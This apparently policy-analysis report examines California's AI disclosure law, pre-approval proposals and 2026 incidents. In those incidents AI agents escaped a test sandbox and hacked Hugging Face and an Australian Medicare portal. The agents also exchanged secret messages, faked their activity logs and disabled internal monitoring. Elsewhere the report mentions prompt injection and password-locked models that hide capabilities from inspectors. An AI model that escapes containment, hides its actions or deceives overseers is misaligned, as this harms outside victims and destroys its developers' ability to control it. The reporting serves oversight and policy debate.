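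A slowdown earlier that summer also became public, but an accident had prompted it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the work on Astra. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

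Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often developers judge their own models correctly, because that would require knowing how many dangerous models they had stopped and how many they had released. Outsiders rarely hear about the stopped models, and they can recognize a dangerous release only if someone finds the danger. The public record makes developers look less careful than they are if they often cancel risky models quietly, and more careful than they are if outside testers overlook serious flaws in released models. State officials might eventually learn about some cancelled models from the confidential summaries of internal use, but S.B. 53 does not require companies to list those models.

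## Does disclosure lead to correction or penalties?

Disclosure makes a model safer only if a company publishes something, someone able to judge it reads it, and a regulator, court, customer or investor then responds strongly enough that the company changes what it does. Since S.B. 53 took effect in January 2026, outsiders have found several apparent breaches in what companies published, but no fine under the law had become public by early December. The clearest changes in conduct followed a cyberattack that, according to state officials, OpenAI had no duty to report. California sued over that attack under older statutes.

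### What California has received

Developers send their incident reports and internal-use summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The public can report incidents there too. Cal OES's first anonymized totals are due in January 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many reports it has received, if any.

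At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The number of reported incidents may not show whether companies are complying, because a count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the threshold for reporting is too high, or that companies failed to report.

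The state is also still hiring people who can judge what companies send. Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors on the Carnegie report about S.B. 53, has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

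### Alleged breaches of published frameworks

So far, outsiders have done the checking that is publicly visible. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cyber risk, but OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards against misaligned behavior that the framework attached to that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded to Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and applied it to its own product. A court could reject that interpretation, but only if the Attorney General brought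 a case.

The Midas Project's next complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as S.B. 53 requires. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations this year.

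OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach and used to give Astra the "Critical" cyber rating. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. The tiers are missing from the model reports, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them privately. Whether OpenAI broke the law may depend on whether it promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them.

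Other companies have interpreted their own rules generously. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and said the rule did not apply to a coding model, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. S.B. 53 was not yet in force, but the same conduct today would give the Attorney General a plausible case because the framework set a numerical limit.

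A company can also avoid breaching a promise by changing it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. This finding and Zhu's count of weakened commitments suggest that publishing standards does not by itself make companies keep them.

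### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find information that would help them do well on the test.

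| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| June to July | Agents get out of the test environment and reach the internet |
| By mid-July | Agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days; Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 20 | OpenAI discloses a separate escape by another unreleased model |
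| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models attacked Hugging Face |
| August 10 | A California official tells legislators that S.B. 53 did not require a report |
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to extend the law to models in training and testing |
| Late August | The research organizations METR and Redwood Research report on the attack |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, told it days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that the agents were outside the test environment. S.B. 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so even a broader reporting rule would not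 have produced a report until OpenAI recognized what had happened.

The public learned a good deal about the agents from the outside investigation. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents left one another secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their own activity logs. But the investigation happened only because OpenAI allowed it. Mission Local reports that the investigators could study only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the failure. Their report was therefore much better evidence about the agents' behavior than about whether managers acted responsibly.

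### The duties that applied

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far less than the law's definition of a catastrophe requires. KQED also reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That explanation may be too broad. The exclusion is part of the clause on deception and covers only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The faked activity logs resemble deception of the developer, so a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI had to report the attack if the episode also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that the law "is not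 intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

OpenAI had a duty to follow its published framework, which covers loss of control and has a section on reporting incidents to outsiders. It also had to give the state confidential summaries about its internal use of models. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but as KQED points out, no similar law required OpenAI to tell the public that its models had done the hacking.

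Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, believes the vetoed S.B. 1047 would have covered the attack. He has an interest in saying so, but that bill would at least have required safety protocols before training began. A transparency report could not have prevented the attack, because it describes a model at release and these agents were running in a test with their filters off. Government approval of public releases would also have missed the danger, unless it covered testing.

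### California's suit

Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A coalition of 15 states separately demanded more transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California then sued in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

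The state brought the case under section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled such tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

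*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an Associated Press report, says Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. S.B. 53's civil penalties are normally far too small to matter to OpenAI, but the older laws let a court intervene in how the company runs its tests. The state therefore did not need a new AI law to seek the stronger remedy, though a breach of S.B. 53 could still support its case, because a claim under section 17200 can rest on a breach of another statute.

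Disclosure helped the state build its case. Bonta contrasts OpenAI's published assurances with what happened, and he cites the company's later reports, including one that agents working inside OpenAI had disabled monitoring. This is roughly what supporters of disclosure hope for, since a company's written claims can later expose it to liability. But that risk also gives companies a reason to publish less voluntarily. A rule that made every developer report the same incidents would reduce the disadvantage for companies that volunteer information.

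OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other companies' models did also break out, but the complaint also concerns what OpenAI told the public and how it dealt with investigators. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and the court has not yet decided whose account is right.

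### The Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents

Hugging Face could monitor its own systems and tell the public what it found, but the Australian government took much longer to learn of a similar case. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026, and that the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". California's complaint apparently refers to the same breach when it mentions foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

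The three-month gap could mean that OpenAI discovered the breach late, or that it knew and told no one. A reporting deadline would help only if OpenAI knew. If it discovered the breach late, it would need better monitoring of its agents. California's law would probably not have required a report in either case, because the breach caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. Schwab and colleagues found that Australia had no binding, economy-wide rules of its own for developers.

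Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic itself reported four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

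Anthropic's account of its own product is fairly unflattering, and other developers could use it to check their test environments. But the disclosures came after the break-ins, and Anthropic still judged its own models' behavior. Mission Local reports that S.B. 53 did not cover these incidents.

OpenAI's announcement may have encouraged others to come forward. When KQED published its account in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and KQED cautioned that the other developers' silence did not mean nothing had happened. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a breakout days after OpenAI's announcement. But voluntary disclosure left gaps. OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it months later from Reuters.

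### Three dismissals at OpenAI

When the law does not require a report, employees may be the only people who can tell outsiders that something is wrong. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

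The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

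Both sides agree that the dispute involves sensitive information, but they disagree about whether the researchers were entitled to share it. Even if the researchers' account is correct, S.B. 53 might not protect them. All three may well be covered employees, but the law protects only reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. METR is none of these, and a worrying test result might not be the kind of danger or violation the law covers.

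An employee who qualifies has a reasonably strong position in court and can recover attorney's fees after winning, according to the California Legislature's summary of the act. But a lawsuit after a dismissal does little to reassure colleagues who are deciding whether to speak. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) had already criticized late amendments that reduced the number of people covered. The OpenAI case shows a different weakness, which is that the law relies on outsiders to check companies' claims but does not clearly protect employees who talk to those outsiders.

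### Changes in conduct after the attack

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and held back internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. The company said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Constantin reports that it also began rewriting its safety rules. The attack itself probably prompted these corrections more than the publicity did, since any company would want to stop its agents from breaking into other businesses. Public attention may have made it harder for OpenAI to resume the paused work quickly.

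OpenAI also asked California to strengthen S.B. 53, a law it had lobbied against. It wants the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information. That requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover a case in the California complaint where agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself, although the company separately asked for better protection of internal controls. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

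Little public evidence suggests that customers or investors forced any of these changes. Employees acted more publicly. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The groups asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by the companies.

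In California, Bauer-Kahan and Senator Josh Becker responded on December 7 by introducing two bills. Bonta, who already enforces S.B. 53, sponsors both, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Bauer-Kahan's A.B. 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, internal use or release, so the bill could apply to a test like the one OpenAI ran in July.

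This gives some support to the idea that disclosure produces evidence for later laws. But most of the public evidence came from Hugging Face, outside investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit, and companies that voluntarily reported their own failures. If the reports that S.B. 53 requires contributed anything, it was through confidential filings that neither the public nor most legislators have seen.

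## What is the case for government approval, and how strong are the objections?

Anderljung and colleagues made the main argument for government intervention in frontier AI in 2023, before the disclosure laws, in a paper whose 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their argument supports pre-clearance only if some harms are irreversible and officials can recognize a dangerous model in time.

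### The argument for intervention

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers can miss them both before and after release.
2. Developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm.
3. Models spread quickly, so dangerous capabilities soon reach people whom no regulator controls.
4. Developers do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe that their models cause.
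5. Self-regulation is therefore unlikely to protect the public well enough, and governments will have to help set safety standards and enforce them.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that models can gain capabilities unexpectedly. They point out that language models' overall performance improved smoothly as the models grew, while particular skills, such as arithmetic or unscrambling words, seemed to appear abruptly. Researchers disagree about whether those jumps are real, but even if they aren't, users also discover new abilities in models after release. Simply asking early models to reason step by step made them much better at solving problems, and access to tools can have a similar effect without changing the model itself.

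Safeguards are unreliable because attackers keep finding ways around them. In a prompt injection attack, for example, hidden instructions in an email make an AI assistant send out its user's private data. The break-ins of 2026 added evidence that developers can also lose control of models that nobody is trying to misuse.

Models spread partly because running a copy costs far less than training the original. As a result, many more people can misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

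The paper mentions the unequal sharing of risk only briefly, but *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, develops the point. Developers collect most of the rewards if a model succeeds, while the whole population shares the risk. Lawsuits could in principle correct this by making developers pay for the harm. But victims would have to prove that a developer was negligent with a technology nobody understands well, and the damages might far exceed what the company could pay. A company that followed the industry's usual practices would probably not be liable, even if those practices were poor.

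Anderljung and colleagues recommend outright that governments support the writing of safety standards, ensure that companies comply with them, and find out more about how companies build models. They also propose initial standards, including outside scrutiny and release rules that depend on the assessed risk. A company that could not confidently reduce a model's severe risks would have to keep it off the market and consider deleting it.

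They leave open whether governments should enforce all this through licensing or through a supervisory authority that could fine companies and, after egregious violations, exclude them from the market.

The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 made similar requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies release them or use them internally. They called these measures, which did not include licensing, the minimum they would expect.

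### The further premises that pre-clearance needs

If developers don't bear all the harm an accident causes, they will probably accept more risk than the public would. This is a good reason for a government to set the standard, and competition makes it stronger. According to *Certified Safe*, companies expect enormous rewards for reaching valuable AI first, which puts any company that spends extra months on testing at a disadvantage. The paper cites a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI pressured its safety team to hurry its tests to meet a launch date. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 shows that a company can resist this pressure, but a careful company can't count on its rivals to do the same.

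A common standard with large enough penalties would solve that problem without requiring officials to approve each model. The case for stopping models in advance depends more on the risk of irreversible harm, since a fine can't undo a mass-casualty attack and a court can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In an appendix on how to define frontier AI, Anderljung and colleagues write that they want to regulate only models that could do such serious harm that remedies afterwards would be insufficient.

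For a model with downloadable weights, the state has to be able to act before release. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can still withdraw it after release, so a power to block might limit the damage even then, provided somebody notices the danger early enough.

Even if a release can't be undone, it doesn't follow that the government must approve it first. A government with early access and the power to block could stop the same model. Requiring approval adds protection where officials would be too slow, too busy or too unsure to object. *Certified Safe* plays down this difference, arguing that a regulator with the power to order recalls is already an approval regulator "in all but name". But if that regulator does nothing, the model stays available, whereas under an approval rule it would not be released.

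The extra protection from government approval is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents per model exceeds the average cost of reviewing and delaying a model. Suppose, for illustration, that one frontier model in a thousand would cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion per model. A review that caught half of the dangerous models would be worth $500 million per model reviewed, and one that caught a twentieth would be worth $50 million. The calculation should count only dangerous models that the company's own tests and a power to block would have missed.

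The case for pre-clearance therefore depends on the quality of the regulator's tests as well as the size of the danger. The premise about unexpected capabilities helps supporters of approval less than it first appears to, because officials may also miss a capability that stays hidden until millions of people use a model. That possibility supports a power to withdraw models after release at least as much as approval beforehand.

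### How an approval system would work

*Certified Safe* describes in detail a possible system modeled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs. A new federal agency would oversee any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold that the American state laws use. The approval process would have five stages.

1. **Design.** The company consults the agency informally and reports how much computing power it plans to use. Most projects below the threshold need nothing further, although the agency can make an exception for an unusual design.
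2. **Permission to train.** The company submits the model's design, its training data and schedule, and its safety and security measures. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this and decides whether training may begin.
3. **Training.** The company tests intermediate versions of the model against its predictions. If the model turns out much more capable than expected, the board can require tighter security or pause the training. Meanwhile the agency, in consultation with the company, draws up the list of requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment for each one.
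4. **Permission to release.** The company runs the experiments and argues that the model meets every requirement. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments without saying in advance which ones, and can add tests of its own. If it is satisfied, it issues a document that lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal.
5. **Monitoring.** The company and the agency keep testing the model as new techniques appear. The company reports incidents, and the agency carries out inspections and can fine the company or suspend or revoke its approval.

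The company would still run most of the tests, but the agency would set the standard, check the results and make the final decision. For example, the agency might require the company with the pathogen filter to stop 99 percent of dangerous requests. If the filter stopped only 97 percent, the company could improve it and repeat the tests, or ask for permission to supply only vetted laboratories. It could no longer lower the requirement to 95 percent and publish its reasons.

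*Certified Safe* doesn't list the requirements an AI model would have to meet, and probably no one could write a complete list today. Rules for aircraft and commercial space launches, by contrast, set numerical thresholds. Once a two-engine airliner has climbed 400 feet above the takeoff surface, it must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. The rules for commercial space launches limit the expected number of casualties to 0.0001.

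### Objections that could defeat approval

Two objections could defeat the case for government approval outright: that nobody can test for the relevant harms, and that dangerous models will come from places the law doesn't reach. In the United States, courts might also strike down part of an approval law because it restricts speech.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) raises the objection about testing. It defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto based on the results, so the veto is only as good as the tests. Drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly know what can go wrong. For instance, many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have standard ways to measure liver damage, and trials include enough patients to estimate how often it happens.

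Frontier AI has no such record. People can describe some catastrophes but cannot give them a meaningful probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. The stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. *Certified Safe* largely accepts the problem. Its most serious category of obstacles to approval includes both writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets them.

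Tests have improved since both works appeared, at least for cyberattacks. Government and company evaluators now often agree about which models can break into well-defended networks. If a model can do this and testers can easily defeat its safeguards, an agency can refuse to approve it without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The agency has much less reason to conclude that a model is safe because it passed the tests, especially since models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

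The objection therefore defeats a general certificate of safety, at least with current tests, but not a narrower rule that requires approval for a few named dangers. It also gives no reason to leave the decision to companies, which rely on the same tests. Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval is impossible. They suggest that governments could start with lighter rules and learn from experience, but acknowledge that this is a risky way to learn about catastrophes from which a society might not recover.

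Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raises the objection about foreign models in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He wrote it in May 2026, after a White House adviser compared possible AI rules to drug approval. Castro argues that pre-approval would burden American companies while foreign developers carried on and anyone could download their open-weight models. He compares this to encryption, where restricting mainstream American providers would do little to stop determined criminals from finding it elsewhere.

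Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people in a country can use, wherever its developer is based. Companies would then have to comply or lose access to that country's market. This should work for companies that want paying customers, but it won't stop a criminal from downloading a model's weights. Carpenter and Ezell consider international agreement far more important for AI than for medicines, partly for this reason. They add that countries don't always converge on the weakest rules, since European drug regulation gradually moved toward the stricter American model.

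Castro's objection could defeat the case for government approval as a defense against misuse, but not as a defense against loss of control. For misuse, the objection's strength depends on how far unregulated models lag behind. If freely available foreign models are six months behind, blocking a dangerous American model keeps its capabilities from attackers for about six months, which defenders could use to fix vulnerable software. If there is no lag, blocking the model does almost nothing to prevent misuse. But if an agency stops an American company from running a model that the company can't control, it prevents that particular accident no matter what people can download from abroad.

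Castro also argues that the underlying problem is insecure software, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI, and that governments should concentrate on fixing it. Better security would help, including against foreign models, but it would do nothing about biological weapons. Anderljung and colleagues also favor stronger defenses, but in addition to regulation. For example, they would have companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences.

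Castro objects on free speech grounds that AI models are information products, closer to books than to drugs. He notes that even a narrow rule requiring former national security officials to submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. The comparison with books is weaker for a model that can break into a computer network by itself, because it can act as well as convey information. A legislature could require approval only for models with such capabilities.

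Advance approval makes the most practical sense for models whose developers publish the weights, but those developers also have the strongest constitutional argument against it. A court could therefore strike down the most useful part of an American approval law and uphold the rest.

### Objections that affect the design

A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers and customers can change an AI model's risks by training it further or building software around it, so an approval law has to define what counts as a new model. *Certified Safe* would require a company to notify the agency before retraining a released model to fix a safety problem, and to repeat some of the tests while the model stayed on sale. Companies change their online models constantly, so the law would also need to exempt minor changes. These rules would be hard to draft,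 but the state disclosure laws already raise a similar problem by requiring new reports for substantially modified models.

Falling costs are a more serious difficulty. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024 will fall from over $150 million to about $1 million by 2028, and below $100,000 before 2030. An agency would want to raise its computing threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to avoid missing dangerous models. It could use several thresholds, with full review only for the largest models. Anderljung and colleagues think that if millions of people could eventually build dangerous models, governments might do better to regulate how people use them and to protect against the harm. Approval may therefore work only while few organizations can afford to train such models.

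The agency would also need people who understand the technology, and few of them work in government. *Certified Safe* cites a 2020 estimate that only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates worked there. For comparison, the FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other experts, and Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

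An AI agency could be much smaller than the bank regulators because it would oversee only a few companies, and it could charge them fees. In 2024, such fees covered $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety. But such fees make an agency financially dependent on the companies it regulates. An understaffed agency would have to delay safe models or approve models it had barely examined, so a legislature should fund and staff the agency before the approval requirement takes effect.

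Even a well-staffed agency might be too slow. Castro notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, while companies develop AI models in months. The comparison exaggerates the likely delay, because evaluators can run most tests on a model much faster than engineers can flight-test an aircraft. The agency could also plan its tests while the company was training the model. But *Certified Safe* assumed that each developer would release a new generation every one or two years, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. An agency that treated each release as a new project could be reviewing several of one company's models at once.

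Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of approval usually comes from the required experiments, not the official decision. AI developers already run many such experiments, so the added cost depends on how much more the agency requires. A legal deadline for decisions would reduce uncertainty. But if a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked agency has only the power to block a model, because the model can be released without the agency's decision.

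Castro also argues that decisions about releases will "inevitably" become political. He suggests that the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases. Anderljung and colleagues likewise warn that narrow political interests or authoritarian governments could abuse the power. A law could reduce the danger by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

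A government can intervene without an approval law, as the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models showed. But under pre-clearance, a hostile official would not need a legal pretext to act against a company, because failing to decide would keep its model off the market. Court review may also be too slow to help when a model is commercially valuable for only a few months. People who don't trust their government to apply the rules fairly could reasonably reject pre-clearance for these reasons and still support letting officials block a model if they had to justify the decision in court.

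Approval could also favor established companies. They can afford more tests, and research cited in *Certified Safe* suggests regulators tend to approve products from larger and older producers faster and on less evidence. The proposal treats this as a minor problem because few small companies train models above the threshold, and it suggests subsidies for those that do. That seems too optimistic if training costs fall as fast as forecast. To keep the industry from gaining too much influence over the agency, Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating officials between roles and making them wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated.

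Finally, a review at release comes too late for models that cause harm inside the company or during testing, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. Approval at release is therefore not enough on its own, and the natural response is to require permission earlier, which has precedents. Anderljung and colleagues note that experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, and that most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens in the United States must register and accept inspections.

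*Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission to begin training a model and to use it internally, but it rates unauthorized internal use as one of the hardest violations to detect. A company could secretly copy a model after training and give it to its engineers. It could also show the agency a "password-locked" model, which appears less capable until someone enters a password. Inspectors might find evidence of this, but employees are more likely to know about it, so the system would need strong whistleblower protections.

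Early approval also doesn't remove the danger of testing, because a licensing agency would want to see the worst a model could do. OpenAI's models escaped while it was measuring their full hacking ability. The agency would therefore have to set rules for the test environment before ordering tests.

Castro would rather give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money for its voluntary testing. This would be useful even if Congress later adopted pre-clearance, because an approval agency would need the same tests and many of the same experts. But under voluntary testing, developers would still decide whether to release their models.

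## What options lie between self-assessment and government approval?

In 2026, American officials, legislators and advocates proposed several ways to check developers' decisions without making every model wait for approval. These range in strength from audits that companies arrange voluntarily to emergency orders that could take a model offline. By early December only the voluntary schemes were operating at the federal level, and none of the bills had become law.

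### Voluntary audits

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to keep their tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members.

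The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some for the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had finished an audit.

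As with the Illinois audit, the auditors do not have to judge whether a company's safeguards are strong enough. The company would still run the tests and decide whether to release the model. A company that refused to cooperate would break a promise to the president but not the law, whereas the Illinois audit will be legally required.

### Early access for government testers

The June 2 executive order goes further than the accord because it lets government staff test the models themselves. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold, and the National Security Agency determines which models reach it and count as "covered frontier models". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that officials also help the developer choose the "trusted partners" who get the model after the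 government's window of up to 30 days. The public release may therefore come even later.

A May draft of the order would have allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation.

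A longer window would give testers more time, but the scheme has other limits. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The order also gives officials no power to act on what they find beyond warning the developer, which may release the model anyway.

Most of the public dispute has been about secrecy. The administration finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On August 4, officials went through it with representatives of more than ten companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

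Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. In a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that the public could not hold officials accountable for a secret process, that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) also reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

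The signatories accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential. That is reasonable for the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. It is much harder to justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes and what a company can do if it disagrees.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework also exempts models whose weights anyone can download. This leaves out the releases for which an early look would be most useful, because nobody can reverse them. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models increase competition and help defenders secure their systems. The exemption is easier to defend while open models lag well behind closed ones, but it would have to end before they caught up.

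### How a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory

A company can safely decline an official's request only if the official has no other way to apply pressure. The administration showed in June that it had another way, when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. Gao (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai, that at the end of the month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved the partners' access one by one.

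Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that the result was a system of soft compliance. Companies nominally volunteer, but have no room to refuse once the White House decides a model threatens national security. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) also describes the order as voluntary in form, but stresses how much machinery it creates, including the classified benchmarks and the review window.

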